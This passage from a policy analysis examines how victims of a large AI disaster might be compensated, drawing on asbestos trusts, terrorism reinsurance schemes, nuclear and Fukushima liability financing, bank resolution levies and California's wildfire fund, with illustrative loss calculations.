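Manville was a fairly favourable case for compensating victims with shares, because the company stopped using asbestos, went on selling insulation, and its shares recovered. The trust sold its stake when Berkshire Hathaway bought the company in 2001. An AI developer would have more trouble dropping the dangerous product, because its models are nearly all it sells. Holding shares would also give victims a financial interest in the company that harmed them selling more AI.

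Two differences from the asbestos case would help the victims of an AI disaster. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so the trust has had to hold money back for people who were not yet ill. After a sudden disaster, a court could count most of the victims within a few years. The trust also had to settle a huge number of claims with money from a company of modest size, whereas Anthropic is worth hundreds of times as much. But many asbestos victims can claim from several companies' trusts, so they may get more than the 10% that one trust pays. Victims of an AI disaster might have only one defendant worth suing.

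### The four losses

The table shows roughly what victims could collect from two hypothetical developers. The rich one has $131 billion in cash, the same as Anthropic, and owes its suppliers $300 billion if it fails. The small one has $5 billion in assets and the same $300 million of insurance as OpenAI, which is a generous assumption. In both cases, a court has held the developer liable for the whole loss, and no contract cap applies.

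| Illustrative loss | Rich developer pays | Small developer pays at most |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion (100%) | $5.3 billion (53%) |
| $100 billion | $33 billion if it goes bankrupt, $100 billion if investors rescue it | $5.3 billion (5%) |
| $1 trillion | $101 billion (10%) | $5.3 billion (0.5%) |
| $10 trillion | $127 billion (1.3%) | $5.3 billion (0.05%) |

The rich developer pays victims more in the larger disasters because their claims are much larger than the suppliers' claims, which gives them a larger share of the cash. Each victim still recovers a smaller fraction of what they lost. Insurance barely matters in that column because $300 million is too small to change the rounded figures.

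Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion more, some of it for existing shareholders. If all of it had gone to the company, victims of the $100 billion loss would collect about $53 billion in a bankruptcy instead of $33 billion. But a company with $800 billion of bills to come spends cash quickly, so much less might be left if the disaster happened in 2028.

Courts would award less than these totals, which include lost sales and $13 million for each death. Victims would therefore collect a larger share of their awards than the percentages suggest, but they would not receive more money.

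Who the defendant is matters most for the $100 billion loss. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have large profits from other businesses, so they can pay damages for years without going bankrupt. BP has put the total cost of *Deepwater Horizon* at about $65 billion, and it paid much of that out of later oil profits. Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. At that rate it would need about 13 years to pay $100 billion, even if it spent the money on nothing else.

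## State-backed reinsurance pools

Insurers sell little cover to OpenAI and other AI developers, partly because they worry about their own losses. They normally limit those losses by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. A company that insures a thousand buildings in Manhattan pays a reinsurer to cover its losses above a certain amount. The reinsurer also covers earthquakes in Japan and storms in Germany, so it can usually pay for a disaster in one place with premiums from the others.

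Governments sometimes reinsure risks that private reinsurers refuse. Several countries have done this for terrorism, and their schemes are the best evidence of how a state might back insurers after an AI disaster.

### How terrorism cover disappeared

Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, so reinsurers can leave a market quickly. In April 1992 an IRA bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in London killed three people and caused hundreds of millions of pounds of damage. Reinsurers told British insurers that they would stop covering terrorism against commercial property in 1993, and the insurers prepared to exclude it from their own policies. In April 1993 a second huge bomb exploded nearby in Bishopsgate, while the government was still passing legislation to replace the lost reinsurance.

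Much the same thing happened to American insurers after September 11, 2001. Until then, ordinary commercial policies had covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars, and reinsurers reimbursed roughly two-thirds of that, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Reinsurers then stopped covering terrorism, and primary insurers did the same.

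The insurance industry as a whole could afford the September 11 claims, but it could not put a price on the next attack. Insurers have a century of records on hurricanes, but terrorists pick their targets and can strike several cities on one day. AI disasters are hard to price for similar reasons. Unlike with terrorism, insurers have begun to exclude AI before any disaster on this scale has happened.

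### How the American programme pays

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002 as a three-year measure and has extended it four times. Insurers must offer commercial customers terrorism cover on the same terms as their other cover, though customers may decline it. In return, the Treasury reimburses insurers for part of what they pay after an attack and charges them nothing in advance.

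The Treasury Secretary first has to certify the attack as an act of terrorism, which requires more than $5 million of losses on commercial policies. Insured losses from certified attacks must then pass $200 million in the year, a threshold known as the programme trigger. Each insurer also has a deductible equal to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before on the eligible kinds of commercial insurance. Above that, the Treasury pays 80% of the insurer's losses:

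Treasury payment = 80% × (the insurer's insured loss − 20% of its premiums)

The programme covers at most $100 billion of insured losses a year, counting payments by both insurers and the Treasury. An insurer that has met its deductible owes nothing for losses beyond that cap, and the Treasury decides how to divide the $100 billion.

Afterwards the Treasury recovers money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies, known as recoupment. By law, the industry is supposed to bear $58.7 billion for 2026, or the whole insured loss if that is smaller. If insurers have borne less than this after the federal payments, the Treasury must collect 140% of the difference. It may also recover the rest of what it paid through a surcharge of no more than 3%.

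Suppose an attack causes $60 billion of insured losses, about as much as the September 11 attacks did. Eligible premiums came to $327 billion in 2025, so insurers' combined deductibles are about $65 billion. If the loss fell on every insurer in proportion to its premiums, none would reach its deductible and the Treasury would pay nothing.

A real attack would hit some insurers much harder than others. If the whole loss fell on a group that collects $100 billion in premiums, again in proportion to premiums, their deductibles would total $20 billion, leaving $40 billion of the loss. The Treasury would pay 80% of that, or $32 billion, and the insurers would bear $28 billion. The Treasury would later have to collect $43 billion, which is 140% of the $30.7 billion gap between $28 billion and $58.7 billion. Spread over three years, that would add about 4.4% to the price of eligible commercial insurance.

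If the same group faces $150 billion of insured losses, total payments are capped at $100 billion, with insurers paying $36 billion and the Treasury $64 billion. Policyholders collect about 67 cents on the dollar even though they bought full cover.

| Insured loss | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Treasury must collect later | Policyholders go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion, spread over all insurers | $60 billion | $0 | $0 | $0 |
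| $60 billion, concentrated | $28 billion | $32 billion | $43 billion | $0 |
| $150 billion, concentrated | $36 billion | $64 billion | $32 billion | $50 billion |

In the last case the Treasury could choose to recover another $41 billion, which would take about four years at the maximum surcharge of 3%.

Congress has never raised the $100 billion cap, and inflation since 2002 has cut its value by more than 40%. Congress has also moved more of the risk to insurers, raising their deductible from 7% of premiums in 2003 to 20%. Insurers accepted this as the market recovered. A government could plausibly do the same with AI, starting with a generous backstop and shrinking it as insurers learned to price the risk.

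### Pool Re and the French scheme

Britain chose to collect money before attacks happen. The government and insurers set up Pool Re, a mutual, in 1993. Its member insurers pass on the premiums they collect for terrorism cover, and after an attack each pays its own losses up to a fixed retention. Pool Re pays the claims above that from a fund it has built up, which has recently stood at around £7 billion. If the fund ran out, the Treasury would lend Pool Re whatever it needed to pay claims, and Pool Re would repay the loan from later premiums. The Treasury charges for this guarantee.

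Pool Re has also persuaded private investors to share the risk again. It now buys £2.85 billion of reinsurance, including £100 million from catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a large enough attack happens. The reinsurance and the fund together total almost £10 billion, or about $13 billion.

The Federal Insurance Office estimates that American insurers earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, enough to pay for another September 11. But nobody has kept the money in a fund. US accounting rules do not let insurers hold reserves for attacks that have not happened, so in quiet years the premiums became profit or paid for other claims.

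France requires property insurers to cover terrorism, so they couldn't drop it when reinsurers withdrew after September 11. They formed a pool for large commercial risks, GAREAT, which has €2.3 billion (about $2.7 billion) of reinsurance, including a €100 million catastrophe bond. A state-owned reinsurer covers losses above the private layers without limit. French law also makes insurers cover contamination from nuclear, biological and chemical attacks, which American property insurers often exclude.

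The British and French guarantees have no cap, so their policyholders would not face the shortfall in the $150 billion example as long as their governments could borrow enough to pay the claims.

### Whether an AI disaster would qualify

Whether the attackers used AI matters very little under the American programme. The Secretary must find that the act was violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, that it did damage in the United States, and that one or more individuals committed it to coerce the public or influence the government. If extremists blew up a chemical plant, the attack could qualify whether or not they had used an AI model.

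Accidents cannot qualify, however large, because nobody is trying to coerce anyone. A faulty model that shut down a payment system for a week would be excluded, as would a theft for money. If an AI agent attacked a power grid against the wishes of everyone who built and ran it, there might be no individual with the required motive. The programme therefore excludes most of what people mean by an AI disaster.

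Even for a certified attack, the federal programme pays only where a policy already covers the damage. Insurers do not have to offer terrorism cover for risks that they exclude generally, so an insurer that adds an AI exclusion to its liability policies could take AI-related claims out of the programme without a change in the law. A similar gap already exists for biological attacks. If terrorists released a pathogen that an AI model had helped them design, the Secretary could certify the attack, but many property and liability policies would not cover the losses. The main exception is workers' compensation, which state law requires to cover injuries at work whatever the cause.

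Cyber attacks also fit the programme badly. It excludes professional liability insurance, which includes some cyber cover. Insurers reported $1.9 trillion of cyber limits for 2025, compared with $159 trillion for commercial property. Total American cyber premiums were about $9.1 billion in 2024. Abraham and Sharkey gave a US figure of $16.6 billion, but that is closer to the worldwide total.

The deductible is another problem because it is based on an insurer's premiums from all eligible policies. Suppose an insurer collects $10 billion a year in eligible premiums, of which $200 million is for cyber cover. Its deductible is $2 billion, so a cyber attack would have to cost it ten years of cyber premiums before the Treasury paid anything.

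### Waiting for a certificate

The Treasury has never certified an attack (Congressional Research Service, *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)*, 2026). It did not certify the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed three people and injured hundreds. Losses on commercial policies were probably too small to qualify, but the Treasury had no deadline for deciding, and local businesses could not be sure how their insurers would treat their claims.

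Certification can also hurt businesses that turned down terrorism cover, because their policies often exclude only certified acts. If the Secretary does not certify an attack, their ordinary policies may still pay. Between 20% and 40% of commercial customers, depending on the measure, have no terrorism cover, so certifying an attack could leave many of them unable to claim.

The Secretary consults the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, but nobody can appeal the decision to a court. In Britain, a tribunal can overrule the Treasury's refusal to issue a certificate, and French cover uses the criminal-law definition of terrorism. Australia also leaves the decision to a minister, who took only a month to declare the 2014 siege of a Sydney café a terrorist incident.

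An AI-enabled attack could take much longer to classify, because officials may not know who did it or why. The American government took about eight months to publicly blame the Russian military for the 2017 NotPetya malware. After someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible.

### Merck and the war exclusion

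Disputes over policy wording can delay payment even when certification is not at issue. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies for losses from NotPetya. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that Russia had carried out the attack and that it therefore fell under the policies' exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government.

Merck sued in 2018, and a New Jersey judge ruled in its favour in December 2021. The judge reasoned that the exclusion had always concerned conventional warfare, and that the insurers could have changed it if they wanted to exclude cyber attacks. An appeal court agreed in May 2023. By then some insurers had settled, and about $700 million was still in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and days before the state's highest court was due to hear the case.

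Merck had enough money to wait, but a small company with its systems down and its insurer refusing to pay could easily have gone bankrupt in those years.

Merck's victory will not help many future claimants, because insurers have tightened their exclusions, as the judge said they could have done. Since 2023 Lloyd's has required its members' dedicated cyber policies to exclude serious attacks by states. The federal programme does not fill this gap, because the Treasury reimburses insurers only for claims that their policies cover. The programme itself excludes only acts in the course of a war declared by Congress, which last declared one in 1942, so a state-backed attack could be certified and still leave the policyholder uncompensated.

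### Who gets the subsidy

The programme is a subsidy in one sense, because insurers get reinsurance without paying a premium. But the Treasury would recover much of the money afterwards, adding 40% to the part it must collect. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the House bill to renew the programme would reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion, according to the Congressional Record (2026). The subsidy is larger for very big attacks, where the Treasury can choose not to recover most of what it paid.

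Some customers also subsidise others, because the surcharge applies to every eligible policy, including those of businesses that turned down terrorism cover. A warehouse owner in Nebraska who has never bought terrorism insurance could help pay for losses at an insured office tower in Manhattan.

This arrangement gives businesses little reason to take more care. The Treasury can vary the surcharge by region and type of insurance, but a tower owner who has paid for guards and barriers pays the same rate as the owner of a similar tower next door who has not. Pool Re collects premiums in advance, which makes it easier to reward precautions, and it has offered discounts for better security. Trout cites evidence that the American programme made insurers less careful than similar schemes abroad did. That fits this difference in design, though the countries also differ in other ways.

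It is less clear how much the private market still depends on the programme. Reinsurers tell the Treasury that they can cover terrorism only because the government takes the largest losses, but they have an interest in saying so. In 2023, insurers other than captives reported $76.6 billion of private reinsurance against a single terrorist attack, so the market has clearly recovered a great deal since 2001. The programme lapsed for 12 days in January 2015, too briefly to test whether cover would vanish again. The Congressional Research Service regards the question as open.

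An AI backstop modelled on the terrorism programme would probably persuade insurers to sell more cover, as that programme did. It would do little to make developers work more safely unless someone charged them according to how careful they were.

### Renewal and a backstop for cyber attacks

The US federal terrorism insurance programme expires at the end of 2027. On June 29, 2026, the House voted 373 to 15 to extend it to 2034 (House Republican Cloakroom, *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026*). The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on September 28, but the two chambers still had to agree on one text (Hemenway, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, 2026). House leaders then scheduled a vote for December 8, apparently on the Senate's version (Newsroom America).

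The House bill would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million starting in 2029. It would also require the Treasury to announce a review within 30 days of starting it and decide whether to certify the attack within another 90 days. If officials lacked information, they could take until a year after the damage occurred. An attack they had not certified by then could never qualify.

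Certification deadlines would have helped businesses in Boston, but they could rule out federal money altogether after a covert attack with an engineered pathogen. It is hard to certify that an attacker meant to coerce the public before anyone knows who the attacker was, and the anthrax investigation ran for years past the limit in the House bill.

The House bill contains nothing about AI or cyber attacks, and the Senate bill as introduced only extended the programme. Proposals for a separate cyber backstop have moved slowly. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, recommended that officials assess whether catastrophic cyber attacks on critical infrastructure called for a federal insurance response. The Biden administration promised to look into the question in its 2023 cybersecurity strategy. The Federal Insurance Office's 2026 report still described a "potential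 cyber risk insurance protection gap".

The strongest reason for a cyber backstop is that it could drop the requirement for a terrorist motive and so cover a faulty update, a criminal attack or a defect in an AI model. That would also make it far more expensive and much harder to define. Officials would need some way to tell a catastrophe from the software failures that happen every day. And because so few businesses have large cyber policies, a backstop that only reimbursed insurers would pay for little of a national outage unless it required or encouraged businesses to buy more cover.

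### Policyholders and everyone else

Suppose terrorists use AI to plan a bombing, the Treasury certifies the attack, and no exclusion applies. Insurers paid for about 40% of the total cost of September 11. If the same share of each illustrative loss were insured, and insurers with $100 billion in premiums bore all of that insured share, the programme would work as follows.

| Illustrative loss | Insured at 40% | Insurers pay | Treasury pays | Share of the whole loss |
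|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $4 billion | $4 billion | $0 | 40% |
| $100 billion | $40 billion | $24 billion | $16 billion | 40% |
| $1 trillion | $400 billion | $36 billion | $64 billion | 10% |
| $10 trillion | $4 trillion | $36 billion | $64 billion | 1% |

This is a favourable case. The insured share would be much lower for an outage or a pathogen, and the Treasury would pay nothing for an accident.

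Most of the money would go to businesses for damaged property and lost income. The programme does not cover life, health or homeowners' insurance, so a family whose house burned down would get nothing from it. If a bomb in a restaurant killed a waiter and a customer, the waiter's family could claim workers' compensation, which the programme supports. The customer's family would get nothing from the programme unless they could show that the restaurant or another insured business was legally responsible.

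Families do sometimes win that argument. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel he fired from, agreed to pay victims $800 million, of which its insurers covered $751 million. But that payment depended on there being a rich defendant with very large insurance policies.

France runs a separate fund for people injured or bereaved by terrorism, and pays for it with a small charge on property insurance contracts. The United States also set up a separate fund for the victims of September 11. Congress created it within two weeks of the attacks, 14 months before it passed the terrorism insurance law.

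## Recovering the cost from the industry

The federal terrorism programme recovers its money from everyone who buys commercial insurance. Other schemes bill the industry whose member caused the loss. The state or a public fund pays the victims first, and the remaining companies repay it over years or decades. Governments have set up schemes like this for nuclear power, banking and wildfires. Politicians like them because taxpayers should pay nothing in the end, but repayment can take half a century and customers often pay much of the bill.

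### How American nuclear operators insure each other

Under the Price-Anderson Act, each American nuclear plant must carry $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes a retrospective premium, a payment that falls due only after an accident at one of them. The maximum is about $158 million per reactor, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). With 95 reactors in the scheme, the premiums come to $15 billion, and the two layers together to $15.5 billion. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to $16.3 billion. (The $13 billion that Trout and colleagues give for the industry's share probably predates an inflation adjustment in 2023.)

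Congress did not want one accident to bankrupt utilities that had nothing to do with it, so it limited what owners have to pay to $24.7 million a year for each reactor. The whole industry therefore pays at most about $2.3 billion a year.

Years to collect the full premium = $158 million ÷ $24.7 million = 6.4

Victims would have to wait for the seventh instalment unless someone advanced the money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can ask Congress to advance it, in which case the state would be lending to the industry. The industry would finish paying for a $10 billion accident in the fifth year.

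After a severe release of radiation, operators also have to waive most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. In return, the operators' liability stops at the cap, so victims could not sue for losses above it, even if the plant's owner were rich. Congress has made no firm promise to pay those losses.

Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy, and supporters reply that it gives victims a reliable source of money. Who is right depends on the size of the accident. A guaranteed $16 billion is better for victims of a medium-sized accident than the right to sue a bankrupt utility. It would be much less attractive after an accident like Fukushima, where damages to the public passed $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar American accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion, because each reactor's release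 would trigger its own round of premiums.

Nobody has ever had to pay a retrospective premium. The most expensive American nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island, led to about $71 million in payments, well within the first layer of insurance.

The shared risk may still have made the industry safer. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. But Trout also credits peer pressure, the threat of tougher regulation and the industry's dependence on public trust, so it is hard to say how much the premiums contributed.

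### Fukushima and the fifty-year loan

Japan had no retrospective premiums when three reactors melted down at Fukushima in March 2011. Tepco, the plant's operator, had unlimited liability but about ¥120 billion of compulsory cover. It now expects to pay ¥13.67 trillion (about $86 billion) in compensation, according to Japan IR (2026), a site that summarises company disclosures. The compulsory cover would have paid less than 1% of that.

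Five months after the accident, parliament passed the *Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation Act* (2011), which created a public body to help Tepco pay compensation. The government gives this body special bonds, which it can exchange for cash as claims come in. It passes the cash to Tepco, which pays the victims. By March 2026 Tepco had received ¥11.48 trillion (about $72 billion) this way, according to Japan IR.

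Tepco and the other nuclear utilities make yearly contributions toward repayment, and Tepco alone makes an extra contribution. The public body also holds a controlling stake in Tepco, which it intends to sell at a profit.

Japan's Board of Audit has pushed back its estimate of when the state will recover its money. In 2013 it estimated that recovering ¥5 trillion would take up to 31 years, according to *Taxpayers take note* (The Japan Times, 2013). By the time the government had issued ¥13.5 trillion in bonds, the board's worst case was 2064, according to rnanews.eu. In its latest report, from November 2026, the board estimated that the state would recover the money in fiscal 2050 at the earliest, according to *東電の賠償に充てた国の資金、回収は最短2050年度* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If Tepco's share price stays where it is, recovery would take 15 years longer, ending 54 years after the accident.

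The share price matters because in 2016 the government was counting on a profit of about ¥4 trillion from selling the shares. In April 2026 the whole company was worth about ¥1 trillion.

The state also charges no interest. Suppose a government lends $100 billion and gets it back in equal yearly payments over 39 years. If the government borrows at 2%, those payments are worth only about $69 billion on the day it lends the money, so taxpayers have given away the other $31 billion. In 2013, Japan's Board of Audit estimated the interest at only ¥79.4 billion, because the government could then borrow at interest rates near zero.

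Electricity customers pay much of the rest. The utilities pass their contributions on to them, and since 2020 the government has been adding about ¥2.4 trillion to network charges, spread over 40 years. Households pay these charges even if they buy from a supplier that has never owned a reactor. The government argued that earlier customers had enjoyed cheap nuclear power without paying enough towards the risk.

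The scheme has kept compensation going to the victims, but it has given the government an awkward interest in Tepco's profits. Tepco's plans depend on running its remaining nuclear reactors, and the government, which supervises those reactors, gets its money back sooner if they run.

Tepco must also pay for dismantling the plant out of the same earnings. The auditors think this could cost considerably more than planned, as Ziegler reported in *Japans Rechnungshof warnt vor steigenden Kosten für die Stilllegung von Fukushima* (2026). In December 2026 Tepco was considering whether to let outside companies take a majority stake in its non-nuclear business, according to *TEPCO May Give Outside Firms Majority Stake in Nonnuclear Biz* (2026). That would bring in money now but leave Tepco with a smaller share of future profits for repaying the state.

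### How the United States closes a failed bank

When a bank fails in the United States, a regulator closes it and hands it to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) instead of sending it through ordinary bankruptcy. This orderly takeover by a public authority is called resolution. The FDIC insures deposits up to $250,000 and funds itself mainly through premiums from banks.

The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes the usual steps for handling a failing bank. Officials examine the bank's books, secretly invite healthy banks to look at them, and hold a sealed auction. The process normally takes 90 days or less, and the winner takes over the accounts as soon as the bank closes. If no buyer is ready, the FDIC can keep the business open through a bridge bank for two years, and can extend that by up to three more.

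By law the FDIC must choose whichever option costs its insurance fund the least. Suppose a failed bank owes depositors $100 billion, half of it insured, and its assets are worth $90 billion. If the FDIC liquidates the bank, everyone gets 90 cents on the dollar. The fund pays insured depositors the missing $5 billion, and uninsured depositors lose the other $5 billion. Now suppose another bank offers to take on all the deposits if the FDIC adds $8 billion. The total loss would be smaller, but the fund would lose $3 billion more, so the FDIC would have to refuse.

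This least-cost test can force odd choices. When First Republic Bank failed in May 2023, the FDIC sold it to JPMorgan, already the country's largest bank, and senators from both parties objected. Kress argues in *"Least-Cost" Resolution* that the test had left the agency little choice.

### The 2023 bank levy

Congress allows one exception to the least-cost test, when following it would threaten the financial system. The Treasury Secretary can invoke the exception after consulting the President, if two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board recommend it. On March 12, 2023, the Secretary used it for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had just failed. The FDIC then protected all their depositors, including those with more than $250,000, but the shareholders lost their investment.

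Whenever the FDIC loses money this way, it must recover the money from the banking industry. To cover its losses from Silicon Valley Bank and Signature, it charged banks 0.0336% of their uninsured deposits each quarter for two years, excluding the first $5 billion at each bank. In the FDIC's example, a bank with $7.5 billion of uninsured deposits would owe $840,000 a quarter. Banks with under $5 billion in assets paid nothing, as the ABA Banking Journal reported in *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023).

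The amount the levy had to recover changed as the FDIC sold the failed banks' assets. The FDIC estimated it at $16.3 billion in November 2023 and $19.2 billion the following March. By September 2025 the estimate had fallen to $16.7 billion (FDIC, *Special Assessment Collection*, 2025), so the agency lowered the rate for the last instalment to avoid collecting too much. It had collected $14.7 billion by the end of 2025 (Gentry, *Fourth Quarter 2025 CFO Report to the Board*, 2025), and the last instalment fell due in March 2026.

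The final cost could still be lower, because the estimate included $1.71 billion that Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company was claiming from the FDIC. In August 2026 a judge ruled that the parent could not pursue the claim (Stempel, *FDIC defeats $1.71 billion claim over Silicon Valley Bank collapse*, 2026). The following month an appeals court sided with the FDIC in a related dispute (Law360, *2nd Circ. Says FDIC Need Not File Claim To Save SVB Setoff*). If these rulings stand, the cost to the industry will fall to about $15 billion, and the FDIC will deduct the difference from the banks' future premiums.

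This is the best example of a levy that worked, but the conditions were favorable. About 110 banking groups shared the bill, which came to roughly 3% of the industry's annual profits. Silicon Valley Bank also had about $209 billion of assets to sell, mostly bonds and loans that other investors would buy. The FDIC could also lend to the buyer. First Citizens took over much of the bank in exchange for $35 billion of debt to the FDIC, and had repaid $8.5 billion of it by July 2026 (Volkova, *First Citizens says it's repaid $8.5B tied to SVB acquisition*, 2026). An AI developer's most valuable asset after a disaster might be the model that caused it, which might be hard to sell.

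The levy was not entirely fair, because Silicon Valley Bank and Signature no longer existed and paid nothing towards it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) points out that if Congress had insured all deposits from the start, both banks would have been paying into the fund for years. It also notes that the rescue gave large depositors less reason to check whether their bank is sound, a form of moral hazard.

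### Europe's fund in advance

Euro area countries collected the money beforehand. From 2016 to 2023 their banks paid into the Single Resolution Fund, until it held about €78 billion (roughly $90 billion), or at least 1% of insured deposits. The fund can help pay for a failing bank only after shareholders and creditors have absorbed losses equal to at least 8% of the bank's liabilities, and its contribution is normally limited to 5% of those liabilities. For a bank with €500 billion of liabilities, shareholders and creditors would lose the first €40 billion, and the fund could add up to €25 billion.

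The euro-area governments also agreed that their joint rescue fund, the European Stability Mechanism, could lend the Single Resolution Fund about €68 billion if it ran short. This required a treaty change, which Italy's parliament voted down in December 2023. A backstop shared by several governments can therefore fail if one country withdraws its support.

An 8% rule would be attractive for AI because a failed developer's shareholders and lenders would lose money before its competitors had to pay. This would be fair, and it might make lenders more careful.

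### California's wildfire fund

California's wildfire scheme resembles an AI levy more closely, because it has only three main members. In January 2019 the utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy, facing about $30 billion in claims from fires its equipment had helped start. Later that year legislators created a fund, with a planned size of $21 billion, for PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric. Half the money comes from the companies' shareholders and half from a charge on customers' bills.

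When a utility's equipment starts a fire, the utility or its insurers pay the first $1 billion of claims and the fund pays the rest. State regulators later decide whether the utility acted reasonably. If it didn't, it must repay the fund, up to a cap that depends on the size of its network (about $4 billion for Edison). Otherwise it owes the fund nothing.

The Eaton Fire tested this arrangement in January 2025. It killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,000 buildings near Los Angeles, and Edison has acknowledged that its equipment may have started it. If the claims reach $20 billion, the fund would pay $19 billion, almost everything it was ever meant to hold, and could recover at most $4 billion from Edison. Customers across the state and shareholders would bear the rest, and about two-thirds of the shareholders' contributions come from the other two companies.

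The fund's administrators warned in 2025 that the fire could exhaust it. That September, legislators agreed to add $18 billion between 2026 and 2045, again half from customers and half from shareholders. They could do that because Californians can seldom choose another grid, whereas AI developers' customers have more options.

### What a levy on AI developers would have to raise

Suppose Congress compensated the victims of an AI disaster with borrowed money and then charged the leading developers for it. At an interest rate *r*, the yearly levy that repays a debt over *n* years is:

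Yearly levy = debt × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

At 4% interest, repaying $100 billion takes $12.3 billion a year over ten years, or $5.8 billion a year over thirty. The longer loan is easier on the companies, but they pay $173 billion in total instead of $123 billion.

One way to judge whether developers could afford this is to compare it with their revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a pace of $68 billion a year. Few other developers publish comparable figures for AI alone, so the table uses an assumed combined revenue of $150 billion a year for the leading developers.

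| Illustrative loss | Yearly levy over 10 years | Share of revenue | Yearly levy over 30 years | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1.2 billion | 0.8% | $0.6 billion | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | $12.3 billion | 8% | $5.8 billion | 4% |
| $1 trillion | $123 billion | 82% | $58 billion | 39% |
| $10 trillion | $1.2 trillion | 822% | $578 billion | 386% |

These figures assume that the state paid the entire loss. If it instead paid families $2 million per death after the $1 trillion disaster and covered no other losses, it would spend $100 billion, and the levy would be the one in the second row.

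The developers could repay a $10 billion loss easily and a $100 billion loss with difficulty. Anthropic lost $567 million on its operations in the third quarter, so to pay a levy it would have to raise prices, spend less on computing or find new investors.

A levy cannot repay the state's debt if the yearly interest exceeds what the levy raises. A levy of 10% on $150 billion of annual revenue raises $15 billion a year, which is just enough to cover 4% interest on $375 billion. A larger debt would grow every year even if the companies never missed a payment.

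### Why few firms make a weak levy

The table optimistically assumes that the industry's revenue stays the same after the disaster. Suppose the company at fault had 30% of the revenue and goes bankrupt, and its customers do not move to other developers. Suppose the other developers also lose a third of their business because customers are frightened or regulators restrict the technology. The industry's revenue would then be $70 billion, and repaying $100 billion over ten years would take 18% of revenue instead of 8%.

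The two banks that failed in 2023 were a small part of a large industry. There are only four or five major AI developers, so if one failed, the levy would lose a large share of its revenue. Developers train on similar data with similar methods, so the survivors' models might well have the same defect, and the survivors would then have their own victims to compensate.

Customers could also avoid the levy. If its AI provider raised prices, a business could switch to an open-weight model, which the developer publishes for anyone to run, or buy from a foreign company that did not pay the levy. Customers of nuclear operators and Californian utilities cannot switch so easily. Congress could reduce this avoidance by taxing computing power instead, because even an open-weight model has to run on someone's chips. But that would also tax companies that use the chips for weather forecasts or video.

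It would be hard to decide which developers should belong to the scheme. The nuclear scheme charges retrospective premiums only for reactors of at least 100 megawatts. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors. Under current rules, the whole plant would need at most $74 million of insurance, and its operator would owe nothing after an accident elsewhere. Exempting small AI developers would keep the cost of entry low, but a small company that built on a powerful open-weight model could still cause a very large loss.

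A broader levy would spread the cost, as the terrorism programme's surcharge does. At its maximum of 3% on about $327 billion of commercial premiums, that surcharge would raise $9.8 billion a year and repay $100 billion in about 13 years at 4% interest. It could not repay $1 trillion, because the interest alone would be $40 billion a year. A levy this broad would also be hard to distinguish from a tax, because shops and farms would be repaying the cost of an AI disaster.

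The industry's growth is the best reason to think it could repay the cost. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times its revenue a year earlier. If the leading developers' revenue reached $1 trillion a year, they could repay a $1 trillion loss over thirty years by paying about 6% of that revenue each year. But the state would then depend on rapid growth in the industry that had just caused a catastrophe. Like Japan with Tepco, it would get its money back sooner by letting the companies expand, and officials might hesitate to impose safety rules that slowed them down.

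Collecting money in advance would avoid some of these problems. The company that later caused the disaster would already have contributed, and the state could charge careless developers more. But a levy of 2% on $150 billion of revenue would raise $3 billion a year, and would take about 22 years to build a fund of $100 billion even if the fund earned 4% a year. The American deposit insurance fund held $153.9 billion at the end of 2025, but more than 4,000 banks pay into it. An AI fund would be nearly empty for its first few years, when many people expect the technology to change fastest, so the state would still need to lend.

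### Keeping a failed developer's services running

A levy raises money only if there is still an industry to pay it, and a failed developer might be providing services that hospitals, banks and government offices use every day. When a bank fails on a Friday, its customers can usually access their money by Monday. The FDIC can transfer a failed bank's accounts and contracts without anyone's consent, and the courts have little power to stop it. It can also replace the bank's directors.

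No American agency has these powers over an AI developer. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress gave the FDIC authority over other large financial companies whose bankruptcy would threaten the economy, but that authority doesn't cover software companies. An AI developer would go to a bankruptcy court, where the judge could let it keep operating. Character.AI's chatbots stayed online during its bankruptcy. But somebody would have to pay for the computing each month, which could cost billions of dollars for a leading developer.

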